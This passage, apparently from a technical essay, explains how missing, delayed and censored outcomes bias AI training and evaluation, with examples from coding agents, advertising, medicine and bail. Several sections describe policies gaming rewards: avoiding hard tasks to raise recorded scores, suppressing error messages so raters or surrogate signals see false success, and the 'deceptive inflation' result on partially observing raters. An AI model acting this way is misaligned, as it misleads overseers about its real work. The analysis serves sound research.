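The policy's recorded score rises by ten points because it attempts fewer hard tasks, even though it hasn't become better at either kind. If the developer instead counts a broken call as a failure, the logit for a broken call on hard tasks changes by 0.1 × (0 − 0.18), or −0.018, so broken calls become rarer.

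This may be what happened at Cursor, though the company hasn't said which baseline it used. In simulated training, developers can generate several attempts at the same task and use their average score as the baseline, as the widely used algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does. A live user normally gets only one response to a request, so the developer must take the baseline from other tasks or from a model's prediction.

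Counting a discarded action as a failure also has a basis in the theory. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm first explores to observe as many rewards as it can, then treats any it has never seen as the worst possible. In their illustration, an agent can go up to some gold, right to a snake, or left to something it can never observe. The algorithm rules out left, even though a treasure worth more than the gold might be there. This caution does little harm with broken tool calls, which rarely help anyone. It would do more harm if Cursor counted every clarifying question as a failure, because Composer would learn to edit when it should ask.

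### Answers that hit a length limit

Developers face the same choice when they train language models to reason through mathematics and programming problems. They cap the length of each answer. If an answer reaches the cap before it gets to a result, nobody knows whether it would have been correct. Developers usually scored such answers as wrong.

*DAPO* (2025), an influential training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, left these answers out of the update instead, on the grounds that sound reasoning shouldn't lose reward just for being long. This "overlong filtering" raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 36. The team later added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows until the cap at 20,480, and the score rose from 38 to 41. The team added its techniques one after another, so the gains might differ in another order.

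Later teams found that filtering makes answers longer. In *UloRL*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that output length rose rapidly, so they went back to scoring overlong answers as wrong, which worked about as well as the gradual penalty. In *VL Norm*'s tests (2025), filtering produced the longest answers of any method, probably because answers that ran over the cap were no longer penalized. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied the share of overlong answers they left out when training coding models. Leaving out more made length grow faster and settle closer to the cap. When they left out all of them, performance rose quickly and then fell.

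The derivation above does not explain this growth, since these teams used variants of GRPO, whose baseline is the average for the same problem. The derivation also treats each action as separate, whereas a language model that becomes more likely to write one long answer becomes more likely to write others. *Cliff* (2026) has a result that fits better, which is that GRPO pushes answers to become longer if the correct answers in a group are longer on average than the incorrect ones, and shorter if the reverse is true. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem, with a cap of 8,000 tokens. Three are correct and average 6,000 tokens, three are wrong and average 5,000, and two hit the cap. If the capped answers count as wrong, the wrong answers average 6,200 tokens and training favors shorter answers. If the developer drops the capped answers, length looks more useful than it is because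 the longest failures are missing. The wrong answers then average 5,000 tokens and training favors longer answers.

Filtering out cut-off answers can still help when the cap is tight. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), about 30% of answers exceeded an 8,000-token cap at the start of training, and filtering stabilized training and improved results. At a cap of 32,000 tokens, training without filtering did better. The model trained that way still did better when both versions could write up to 64,000 tokens at test time, even though its answers were shorter. A tight cap probably cuts off many answers that would have been correct, so labeling them wrong is often a mistake. With a generous cap, a larger share of the answers that reach it would probably never have become correct.

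Agents that carry out long tasks can also run out of time or turns. *SWE-Master* (2026) trained agents to fix software problems, limiting each run to 150 turns, 90 minutes and about 108,000 tokens. When runs that hit a limit were left out, reward fell and then training collapsed, contrary to what an earlier project, DeepSWE, had reported. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues warn in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that discarding such runs removes the examples that would teach an agent not to get stuck in a loop. They keep these runs and subtract a penalty that grows with the number of steps beyond a threshold.

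Developers still differ on whether to leave out runs that hit a limit. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves them out, partly so that penalties don't discourage long exploration. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the earlier findings as mixed. The company decided against filtering after seeing no benefit in small experiments. Li and colleagues leave out only a random share of the capped answers that don't end in repeated text. For agents with generous limits, the evidence favors counting a run that hits the limit as a failure, or at least penalizing it. But these experiments differ in models, tasks and caps, and few isolate the effect of filtering.

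### Raters who see only part of the work

An outcome can also be partly hidden from the person who judges it, since much of a modern assistant's work happens where users don't see it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a rater who compares two runs of a system but sees only part of each, such as a log file. The rater tends to prefer the run that seems better, given what they believe happened. A reward model trained on these comparisons predicts how good a run looks to the rater, no matter how many comparisons it learns from.

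The main theorem applies when the same events always produce the same log and the policy that looks best to raters differs from the policy that is best. Compared with the best policy, the one that looks best must then have at least one of two faults. It may cause raters to overestimate its work more, which the paper calls deceptive inflation. Or it may cause them to underestimate its work less while achieving worse real results, which the paper calls overjustification. Because this policy looks better than the best policy but performs worse, its apparent performance minus its real performance must be higher. That requires more overestimation or less underestimation.

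Two invented examples show how each fault arises. In the first, an agent installing software can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. A rater who sees no error can't tell whether the agent skipped the step or hid a failure. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, training favors hiding errors. In the second, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent asks for a detailed log, which raters would rather not read. If the rater suspects that a missing message means the agent skipped the step, training favors the detailed log. Neither trust nor suspicion is safe in general, because the right response to an empty log depends on what the agent does, and training keeps changing that.

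Knowing what raters believe helps, but it isn't always enough. Lang and colleagues tested a training method that takes the rater's beliefs into account in four small simulations. It found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The standard method found it in none. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so we can't learn how the rater values the two cases separately, however many comparisons we collect. This is a failure of identification, like the one with the silent patients.

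Later papers study raters' beliefs more closely. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) works out when the ambiguity disappears. Roughly, the rater's beliefs across everything they might see must cover every combination of relevant features that can occur. The paper also relaxes the requirement to know those beliefs exactly, but its results are theoretical. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which changing what people believed about an agent's abilities changed which of its actions they preferred. Ratings of identical behavior can therefore depend on what raters have heard about the system. *RLHS* (2025) instead shows raters a simulation of what would happen next before they give feedback. This should help if the simulation is accurate about the consequences that raters would otherwise miss.

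### What to track during training

A developer can look for these problems by tracking three rates at every checkpoint (a saved version of the policy):

- the discard rate, meaning the share of cases that the pipeline drops
- the reply rate, meaning the share of cases in which a user or patient responds
- the abstention rate, meaning the share of cases in which the policy declines, asks a question or otherwise does nothing that anyone can score

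Each rate needs to be split by task difficulty because the average can hide the change. In the numerical example, after five updates the policy issues broken calls on 13% of hard tasks and 8% of easy ones, but the overall rate is 10.5%, barely above the original 10%. The measure of difficulty should stay fixed during training. One option is the success rate of an older version of the policy on similar tasks where every outcome is known. A measure based on the current policy's recorded outcomes would be affected by the same missing data.

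Some recent papers report how often answers hit the length cap. In *PAEC* (2026), the share was about a tenth at the start of training and did not increase later, so growing length is unlikely to explain the improvement. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with a simpler method that trains a model on its own successful answers. The GRPO models hit the cap on 1.3% to 10.3% of test problems, compared with at most 3.3% for the simpler method. Even when the paper counts all of GRPO's capped answers as wrong and all of the other method's as correct, GRPO leads by 6.0 to 7.8 percentage points. On a separate set of unfamiliar problems, 20% to 55% of GRPO's answers hit the cap, and the paper draws no conclusions from those results.

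A change in one of these rates is a reason to look at individual cases, though the change is sometimes harmless. For example, a policy may ask more questions because users have started sending vaguer requests. Keeping an older version running on a small random share of traffic would show whether the users or the policy had changed. Cursor also separately tests how Composer handles ambiguous prompts and whether it edits code when it should only answer a question. These tests can help show whether a fall in editing is an improvement.

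The reply rate is the weakest of the three checks. In the advice example, 26% of patients reply under style A and 28% under style B. If training moves the policy from an even mix of the two styles to B alone, the reply rate rises from 27% to 28%, which few developers would notice. But the share of recovered patients who reply rises from 29% to 40%, and the share of unrecovered patients who reply falls from 23% to 10%. The developer can't see either change without finding out what happened to some of the patients who never replied.

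## Handling outcomes that have not arrived yet

Some patients who haven't reported back to the health assistant will do so next week. Their outcomes are missing only because too little time has passed. These cases are easier to handle than most missing outcomes because the developer knows how long ago each case began and can learn from older cases how long outcomes usually take. The methods come mainly from medicine, where they form a field called survival analysis, and from online advertising.

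### Choosing a follow-up window

A short follow-up window provides labels for nearly every case quickly, but it misses harm that appears later. Lengthening the window catches more of that harm but leaves most recent cases without a label yet.

In advertising, waiting longer for outcomes makes labels more accurate but delays training. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui, Morishita et al., 2020) examined conversions, the purchases or other actions that advertisers pay for, in data from the advertising company Criteo. About 30% came within an hour of the click, but half took more than a day and 13% took more than two weeks. If a system waited two weeks before labeling each click, it would still mislabel that 13%, and the model would learn nothing from the latest two weeks of campaigns. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training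 with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana et al., 2019) reports that at Twitter even a five-minute delay in updating the model could be very damaging.

Developers who train language models on live use face the same choice. If Cursor ran its five-hour training cycles back to back, a bug that surfaced three months after Composer wrote it would come from a version more than 400 cycles old.

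The window can also change which action looks better. Suppose 20% of an assistant's fixes in style A eventually fail, and three-quarters of those failures happen in the first week. In style B, 30% eventually fail, but only a third of those failures happen in the first week. With a one-week window, the recorded failure rate is 15% for A and 10% for B. In the earlier notation, q0, the chance that a failure gets recorded, is 0.75 for A and 0.33 for B. A policy trained with this window could earn more reward by making fixes that fail later, even if more of them fail.

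Good outcomes can also be reversed. In *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) study purchases on the shopping app Taobao that buyers later return for a refund. If data collection stops early, missed purchases make a recommendation look worse than it was, and missed refunds make it look better. The researchers count purchases within three days of a click and refunds within six, although they note that refunds can come weeks later.

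### Estimating failures from unfinished cases

A developer can use cases whose window is still open. Suppose an assistant has made 100 software fixes, and the developer wants to know what share fail within three months. Ten fail in the first month, and 40 others then leave observation, perhaps because the assistant made them only a month ago. Of the 50 that remain, 10 fail in the second month and 20 then leave observation. Of the last 20, 4 fail in the third month.

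The developer knows that 24 fixes failed and 16 worked for the full three months, but doesn't know whether the other 60 will last that long. Among the 40 resolved cases, the failure rate is 60%. This figure is biased upward because a failure resolves a case immediately, but a success takes three months to confirm. Counting the 60 unknown fixes as working gives 24%, which is right only if none of them fail.

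The Kaplan-Meier estimate uses data on each fix for as long as the developer can observe it. It relies on the hazard, which is the chance that a fix fails in a given period if it was still working when the period began.

| Month | Working and observed at start | Fail | Hazard | Estimated share still working at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 20% | 72% |
| 3 | 20 | 4 | 20% | 57.6% |

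The last column multiplies the chances of surviving each month: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576. The estimated failure rate is 42.4%. A fix observed for only one month counts toward the first hazard but not the later ones. With exact times instead of months, the hazard becomes a rate h(t), and the probability of surviving to time t is exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du) (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018, *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*).

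The estimate's standard error is about 8 percentage points because the third month's hazard comes from only 20 fixes. It would have been about 5 points if the developer had followed all 100 fixes to the end.

Kaplan-Meier assumes that fixes that drop out of observation would have failed at the same rate as those that remain. Training can break this assumption even when fixes drop out only because they are recent. The recent fixes come from the newest version of the policy, while the hazards for months two and three come entirely from older versions. If the new version's bugs take longer to surface, the estimate will be too optimistic until enough time has passed to see them. Estimating each version separately avoids this mixing, but nobody can observe a three-month hazard for a version released last week.

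### Weighting by the chance of staying observed

Kaplan-Meier estimates a rate for a group, but training requires a number for each case. Statisticians get that number by weighting each resolved case by one divided by its probability of remaining under observation until it resolved. This method is called inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting.

After the first month, 50 of the 90 working fixes stayed under observation, so the probability of staying was 5/9. After the second, 20 of 40 stayed, a probability of 1/2. A failure in month one therefore counts once, a failure in month two counts 9/5 = 1.8 times, and anything resolved in month three counts 1.8 × 2 = 3.6 times. The weighted failures add up to 10 + 10 × 1.8 + 4 × 3.6 = 42.4, and the 16 weighted successes add up to 16 × 3.6 = 57.6. The two totals sum to the original 100 fixes and give the same answer as Kaplan-Meier. A developer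 using REINFORCE could multiply each resolved case's update by its weight and leave out the unresolved cases.

The probability that a customer keeps sharing data can depend on anything the developer has recorded. If customers with large codebases are more likely to stop sharing, the developer can estimate a separate probability for them. This removes the bias if the unresolved outcomes are missing at random.

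The method fails when customers leave because of how well their fixes are working and the records don't capture this. Suppose customers stop sharing data when they notice trouble, so that the fixes we can no longer track fail at 40% a month instead of 20%. About 26 of the 40 fixes lost from the records after the first month then fail, as do 8 of the 20 lost after the second, and the true overall failure rate is about 58%. If customers instead leave because everything works and they no longer need support, and their fixes fail at 10% a month, the true rate is about 34%. The records are identical in both cases, so the weights still give 42.4%. Without an assumption about the untracked fixes, we can conclude only that the rate is between 24% and 84%.

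The last measurement before someone drops out can help. If a clinic records a symptom score at each visit, the weights can account for the higher dropout rate among patients whose scores are worsening, but not for a decline that begins after the last visit and keeps the patient from attending the next one.

### Deaths, deletions and changes of treatment

A fix can also stop being observable because someone deletes the file it was in. The fix can no longer fail, so it is a mistake to treat it as censored, as though it might still fail next month. Statisticians call the deletion a competing event. In medicine the usual example is death, since a patient who has died can't relapse.

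Suppose the 40 fixes that left after the first month were all deleted, while the 20 that left after the second still existed but were no longer tracked. Ten of the 100 fixes fail in the first month. That leaves 50, of which 10 fail in the second month. Of the 40 still working, an estimated 20%, or 8, fail in the third month. The share that fails within three months is therefore 28%. The Kaplan-Meier figure of 42.4% estimates the share that would fail if nobody ever deleted a file, and it is valid only if the deleted fixes would have been as likely to fail as the others.

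Neither number is automatically a good reward. A treatment that kills patients quickly prevents relapses, so a policy rewarded for avoiding relapse should also be penalized for deaths. A deletion could mean that a programmer found the fix useless or that the project dropped the feature, and the AI developer has to find out which before deciding how the deletion should affect the reward.

Changes of treatment raise a similar problem. Patients often switch drugs because the first one isn't working, so treating them as censored at the switch assumes that they would have done as well as patients who had no reason to change. SANAD, a trial of epilepsy drugs, avoids this by counting withdrawal of a drug because of side effects or poor seizure control as an outcome. A policy trained on that outcome isn't rewarded for recommending drugs that patients stop taking for those reasons.

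### Separating whether from when

For many outcomes, the event may never happen. Most people who click on an advertisement don't buy anything, so a user who hasn't bought after a day may buy later or not at all. The standard model for this comes from *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014), which dealt with purchases made up to a month after the advertisement.

The model has two parts. One predicts p(x), the probability that a user with features x will ever buy. The other predicts the delay for those who do, using an exponential distribution with rate λ(x), so that the average delay is 1/λ(x). Leaving out the x for brevity, the records then have these probabilities:

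purchase after a delay d: p × λe^(−λd)

no purchase after waiting time t: (1 − p) + p × e^(−λt)

The second line adds up the people who will never buy and the buyers who haven't bought yet. Dividing the second group by the total gives the chance that a silent user will still buy:

p × e^(−λt) / (1 − p + p × e^(−λt))

Suppose 20% of users eventually buy, with an average delay of two days. A user who has been silent for one day has about a 13% chance of buying later. After a week of silence, the chance is 0.7%. Silence therefore becomes a negative label gradually, at a rate that depends on how long similar buyers usually take.

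Developers can fit both parts with the EM algorithm, which alternates between two steps. They first use the current models to calculate this chance for every silent user. They then refit the models, counting a user with a 13% chance as 13% of a buyer and 87% of a non-buyer, and repeat both steps until the estimates barely change. After training, they need only the purchase model to make predictions.

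Real delays rarely follow an exponential curve. Yasui and colleagues found a 24-hour cycle in the delays, because people browse more at certain times of day, and the pattern differed between campaigns. Yoshikawa and Imai replaced the exponential curve with a hazard function that can take many shapes, and got better predictions on real data. A more flexible curve doesn't help with delays longer than the records cover, because the split between slow buyers and non-buyers then depends on the assumed shape.

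Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, express the difficulty in one equation:

rate within a short window = rate within a long window × share of those conversions that arrive early

If 2% of users buy on the first day, it may be that 4% will buy within a month and half of those buy on the first day, or that 20% will buy and only a tenth of those do. First-day labels can't distinguish these cases. The team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou therefore uses different data to train two models. It uses recent clicks to train the model that predicts whether people buy, and newly arrived purchases, including those from old clicks, to train the model that predicts when.

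Newly arrived purchases can also give a wrong picture of how long buyers take. If traffic was ten times its usual level a week ago, today's purchases will include many with a seven-day delay, even though buyers are no slower than before. *TWICE* corrects for this using the number of purchases it had predicted from each earlier period's clicks. In a live test, the system raised revenue by 1.9% and conversions by 2.1%, and Kuaishou then deployed it to all its traffic. The correction assumes that delays within each group of similar clicks follow a stable pattern, which the company describes as an approximation.

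Other companies have used simpler corrections. Yasui and colleagues, at the Japanese advertising company CyberAgent, cut off their log at an earlier date and used the later records to find which apparent non-buyers had gone on to buy. They trained a model to predict these errors and used it to give recorded purchases more weight and recent non-purchases less. Their method outperformed an existing one in offline and live tests. A developer of software fixes could do the same with last quarter's log if delays have not changed since.

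At Twitter, Ktena and colleagues counted every video advertisement as a failure as soon as a user saw it, then added the same example again as a success if the user clicked. This keeps the model up to date but lowers the click rate it learns. If the true click rate is p, each negative example comes with p positive ones on average, so the success rate in the training data is b = p/(1 + p). The true rate is therefore p = b/(1 − b). The team compared several corrections for these false negatives, and live experiments showed a 55% gain in revenue per thousand requests over training with no correction. Because that baseline is weak, the gain doesn't show that Twitter's method is better than Kuaishou's.

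The team also found that results from small models may not carry over to large ones. Chapelle's loss function performed best when they trained a linear model on public data, but all the newly proposed losses beat it when they trained a neural network on Twitter's own data. Using Chapelle's loss would also have required storing repeated snapshots of each example as its waiting time grew.

These models treat a purchase as final. To account for refunds, Luo and colleagues multiply the predicted chance of a purchase by the predicted chance that the buyer keeps it. In one comparison, predicting the two chances separately overestimated the number of kept purchases by about 4%, while predicting kept purchases directly overestimated it by about 24%. Both methods ranked cases almost equally well. The overestimate could matter for a reward model if it is larger for some responses than for others.

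### Reinforcement learning with censored outcomes

Doctors usually make a series of decisions, and a treatment that helps in the first month can limit the options in the sixth. Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method for such problems, estimates the value of each action in each situation, assuming the best possible decisions afterwards. It can do this by starting with the last decision and working backwards.

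Censoring breaks this procedure because some patients' records stop before the last decision. In *Q-learning with censored data*, Goldberg and Kosorok (2012) adapted the procedure using the weights described above, so that patients with complete records also represent similar patients who left. They also allowed the number of treatments to vary, since a cancer patient may have one line of treatment or three. A 2011 algorithm had handled censoring with a fixed number of stages, but without a proof that it would find good policies. Goldberg and Kosorok proved that their policies approach the best achievable survival time as data accumulate, if the model can represent the true values. They tested the method in a simulated trial.

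The proof assumes that leaving the study is unrelated to both the patient's characteristics and their survival. It also requires some chance of staying under observation until a final time τ, which is the positivity condition applied to time. Nobody has data on survival beyond τ, so the method maximizes restricted mean survival, which counts each patient's survival only up to τ. In the software example, if τ is three months and failures come at the end of each month, a fix works for an average of 1 + 0.9 + 0.72 = 2.62 months. Training a policy on this measure does not favor a fix that lasts ten years over one that lasts three months.

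A newer method produces decision trees, which doctors can read. *Censoring-Aware Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning for Estimating Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Censored Outcomes* (Paul and Greiner, 2025) combines censoring weights with a model's predictions of survival. Paul and Greiner took 65,486 hospital records of patients with coronary artery disease and simulated two rounds of treatment, with about 62% of survival times censored. With two treatments to choose from and τ set at 52, their policy achieved a restricted mean survival of 46.4, against 34.5 for ASCL, another recent method. It chose the right first treatment for 93% of patients, compared with 71% for ASCL.

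The size of the advantage depended heavily on the censoring pattern. When the simulation drew censoring times evenly from a fixed range and τ was 13, the scores were 12.8 and 12.6. In every version, censoring was either random or depended on recorded blood tests, so the experiment did not test cases where patients leave because of an unrecorded decline. Real hospital data would be harder to handle, since doctors discharge patients partly because the patients are improving.

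Paul and Greiner also tested their method on data from 574 patients in the SANAD epilepsy trial. Its estimated mean time before treatment failure was 1,743, presumably in days, against 1,509 for ASCL, and the difference was statistically significant. No patients received treatment under either policy, so the comparison relies on patients whose doctors happened to choose what the policy would have recommended. Doctors had also set the doses using their own judgment. The result is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than a trial of the policy would be.

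In these medical studies, the censoring comes from outside the policy. Chen, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring*, study a system whose own predictions cause the censoring. A cloud provider forecasts demand for AI services and sets its capacity accordingly. If demand exceeds capacity, the provider learns only that demand was at least as high as its capacity.

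Suppose demand is 40, 60 or 80 units with equal probability, so the average is 60. A provider with capacity for 60 sees the exact demand only when it is 40 or 60, and those figures average 50. If it lowers capacity to 50 to match, it sees exact figures only on days when demand is 40, so it lowers capacity again, to 40. It is then short of capacity on two days out of three, even though its exact records all match its capacity. Chen and colleagues prove that mixing in older, complete data reduces this downward bias but doesn't remove it.

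Their algorithm keeps the shortages in the training data. It estimates how far demand probably exceeded capacity, assuming that demand follows a bell curve, and penalizes the policy accordingly. The penalty grows with each consecutive shortage, which pushes the policy to raise capacity so that real demand can be observed again. They tested this by replaying records from Alibaba's cloud, with shortages costing twice as much as equal amounts of spare capacity. Removing the estimated penalty raised total costs by 24% to 58% across the three sets of records. On one set, a version with a different forecasting model had lower costs than the full system. Two of the three sets cover only 23 hours, and none of the tests used a live service.

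No such algorithm can recover all of the missing information. Gundem and Qi (2025), in *Offline Dynamic Inventory and Pricing Strategy*, consider a shop that sells out of a product and so never learns how many more customers wanted it. Because today's demand also helps predict tomorrow's, each sellout hides part of what the shop needs for its next decision. They show that such records may not be enough to learn the policy that would be best if demand were fully known. The records can't show what would happen under a policy that leads to longer runs of sellouts than any in the data, so Gundem and Qi also propose a version of their algorithm that assumes the worst where data are thin.

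### Early signals in place of late outcomes

Developers often avoid the wait by training on something they can measure sooner. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) notes that an advertiser sees clicks within seconds, while sales take hours or days. Statisticians call such a stand-in a surrogate. A surrogate s is safe to use for comparing actions if, once its value is known, the action provides no further information about the final outcome:

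E[R | x, a, s] = E[R | x, s]

The action must therefore affect the outcome only through the surrogate. The relationship between the surrogate and the outcome must also be the same in the data used to learn it and in the cases where the developer applies it. A strong correlation between the surrogate and the outcome does not guarantee either condition.

Suppose a developer uses a first week without error reports as a surrogate for whether a fix still works after three months. In past data, 60% of fixes had a quiet first week, and 90% of these lasted. Only 40% of the others lasted, so the overall rate was 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%. The policy then learns to write code that suppresses error messages, and the share of fixes with a quiet first week rises to 90%. Based on the past rates, the developer would predict that 85% of fixes will last. But suppressing messages repairs nothing, so the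 true rate is still 70%, and the rate among fixes with a quiet first week has fallen from 90% to 73%.

Meta's hearts have the same weakness, because a policy can learn to get more of them by saying goodbye. Purchases on Taobao are an imperfect surrogate even without such gaming. Items with higher purchase rates generally had lower refund rates, but refund rates rose again among the items with the highest purchase rates.

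Early signals are more useful when the developer keeps checking them against some final outcomes. Takehi and colleagues propose a method called HyPeR, which combines secondary rewards that are always available, such as clicks, with a target reward that is only sometimes recorded. When the data come from the policy being trained, the core of the method is to give each case the value

m + (O / p) × (R − m)

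Here m is a model's prediction of the final outcome from the situation, the action and the early signals, and p is the probability that the outcome is recorded. If the outcome is missing, O is 0 and the estimate for that case is m. If it is recorded, O is 1 and the estimate is m plus the prediction error (the recorded outcome minus m) divided by p.

In the example of suppressed errors, suppose the developer makes 1,000 new fixes and follows a random 200 of them for three months, so that p = 0.2. The model predicts that 85% will last, but only 70% of the 200 do, so the average error is −15 percentage points. Each followed fix counts five times, so the 200 represent all 1,000, and the correction lowers the estimate for the whole group to 70%. Takehi and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased even when the early signals predict badly, as long as the observation probabilities are right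 and the older policy that gathered the data had some chance of taking every possible action. Good early signals make the estimate less noisy.

They also found that giving the secondary rewards more weight than they have in the developer's true goal can improve the resulting policy. This adds some bias but reduces noise, and it helps most when data are scarce. In simulations where 20% of target rewards were recorded, HyPeR did better than methods that used only the target reward or only the secondary ones.

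The team also tested HyPeR on KuaiRec, a dataset in which 1,411 users each watched all 3,317 videos. The target was the share of each video that a user watched, and the team again hid 80% of these values at random. HyPeR scored higher than the competing methods on a weighted combination of target and secondary rewards. This test was easier than most real problems because two of the four secondary rewards were calculated from the target itself. One of these, for example, was whether the user had watched less than half the video.

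Delayed outcomes can also violate HyPeR's assumption that the probability of observing an outcome doesn't depend on what the outcome is. A failed fix is recorded immediately, but a successful one can be confirmed only after three months. The developer can avoid this problem by using final outcomes only from fixes that are at least three months old, and early signals from all fixes. But the older fixes come from earlier versions of the policy, so if a newer version has just learned to suppress error messages, the correction won't reflect this for three months.

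## Handling outcomes that only a decision reveals

Some outcomes stay missing however long the developer waits. These include selective labels, such as the results of diabetes tests that clinicians in the Kenyan trial didn't order. Bail decisions also hide outcomes, since a defendant jailed until trial can't miss a court date. People whose outcomes are recorded usually differ from those whose outcomes are missing, because the doctor or judge was trying to tell them apart.

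### Bail decisions and the contraction method

The standard example comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017). American judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial, based partly on the risk that the defendant won't return to court. A developer who wants to predict that risk has outcomes only for the defendants judges released.

Suppose 1,000 defendants have the same written record. Judges release the 600 who seem reliable in person, and 15% of them miss a court date. Of the 400 who stay in jail, 40% would have missed one if released. A model trained only on the written records and outcomes of the released defendants would predict a 15% risk for all 1,000, but the true figure is 25%.

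The outcomes in this example are missing not at random, because the judges acted on impressions that nobody recorded. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such private information leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), the data may then narrow the answer only to a range. Its methods for finding a single answer require that outcomes be missing at random and that every kind of case have some chance of release.

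Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a way around this called contraction, which uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns 1,000 cases at random to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, 180 of whom miss a court date. The strict judge releases 700, 112 of whom miss one. To test an algorithm at the strict judge's release rate, the analyst starts with the 900 defendants the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known, and so doesn't have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. The algorithm picks the 200 with the highest predicted risk, and the analyst treats them as jailed. If 90 of those 200 missed court, the remaining 700 account for the other 90 failures, which is 22 fewer than under the strict judge.

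The comparison is fair only if the court assigns cases at random, so that both judges see similar defendants. A released defendant must also behave the same way whichever judge made the decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that bail complicates this comparison because judges often set an amount of money, and the defendant goes home only if they can pay it. Two judges with the same release rate may therefore release different people, and a defendant with more money at stake may be more likely to return to court.

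Contraction also can't test a rule that releases more than 90% of defendants, or one that would release any of the 100 whom the lenient judge jailed. The analyst tests a combination in which the lenient judge jails 100 people and the algorithm jails 200 more. If the lenient judge was good at spotting risks that don't appear in the records, the algorithm gets some of the credit for that. The result also depends on a single judge's cases, so it can be noisy.

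Chen, Li and Mao (2025) treat the same idea more formally in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*. They use the judge as an instrumental variable, something that affects whether an outcome gets recorded but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. In the example, the strict judge's cases show that between 11.2% and 41.2% of defendants would miss court if all of them went free, depending on what the 300 in jail would have done. The lenient judge's cases narrow this to between 18% and 28%. Because defendants were assigned to judges at random, the narrower range applies to both judges' defendants. The paper gives conditions under which such data determine a classifier's error rate exactly, and derives ranges for the error rate when they don't. A preprint of the paper calls contraction a heuristic.

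Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) also used differences between judges to study bail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges in its study did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct (reported in Courthouse News, *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*).

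These results might tempt a court to let an algorithm decide alone, but that would make its mistakes much harder to find. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes what happens when a model makes the decision. The model gives each person a score f(x), and the outcome is recorded only if the score reaches a threshold τ:

O = 1 if f(x) ≥ τ, and O = 0 otherwise

The probability of observing an outcome is exactly 0 below the threshold. This violates positivity, so reweighting the accepted cases can't make them represent the rejected ones. If a lender's model wrongly scores all self-employed applicants below the threshold, none of them gets a loan, and no repayment data can reveal the error. Human judges disagree, so one judge sometimes releases a defendant whom another would jail, and the outcome can then be observed. A court that replaced its judges with one fixed rule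 would lose this information.

### When untested patients count as healthy

Developers of clinical models often count patients without a test result as healthy. Suppose 10% of patients in each of two groups have a disease, and doctors test a random 50% of the first group and a random 20% of the second. If the untested count as healthy, the records show disease in 5% of the first group and 2% of the second. A model trained on these records that can tell the groups apart will predict that the second group has less than half the risk of the first. If doctors then use the model to decide whom to test, they will test the second group even less.

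Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) call this pattern disparate censorship in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* and work out when it harms a model's ranking of patients. They measure ranking with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

If the two groups have the same mix of recorded features, and those features predict the disease equally well in both, unequal testing creates no gap in ranking between them. If the groups in the example are the same size, a model that can't tell them apart would predict 3.5% for everyone, which is far too low by the same amount for both groups.

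Gaps in AUC between groups can appear when one group is at higher risk. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens simulated doctors who test only patients above a certain level of risk, then raised that level for one group at a time. The gap grew as doctors missed more cases in the higher-risk group, but it never exceeded 0.01 when the level was raised for the lower-risk group, because that group had fewer cases to miss.

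Gaps can also appear when the signs of a disease differ between groups, as heart attack symptoms can between women and men. Doctors who look for the signs typical of men will miss some women who are seriously ill, and a model trained on the results will rank those women too low. If doctors miss only the least risky cases within each group, the ranking stays correct. The theorems assume that recorded features separate sick patients from healthy ones perfectly, which never happens in practice, so they are more useful for showing where to look for problems than for establishing that a model is safe.

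Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, compared how often White and Black patients were tested in the emergency departments of two teaching hospitals, one in Boston and one in Michigan. In Boston, 69.6% of White patients and 60.5% of Black patients had a complete blood count, a gap of 9.1 percentage points. Among patients matched on age, sex, main complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency), the gap was 1.7 points in Boston and 2.0 in Michigan. The gap for blood cultures, which help doctors diagnose serious infections, was 0.9 points in Boston and 0.7 in Michigan. Black patients were about 2 points more likely than White patients to get a troponin test, which detects heart damage.

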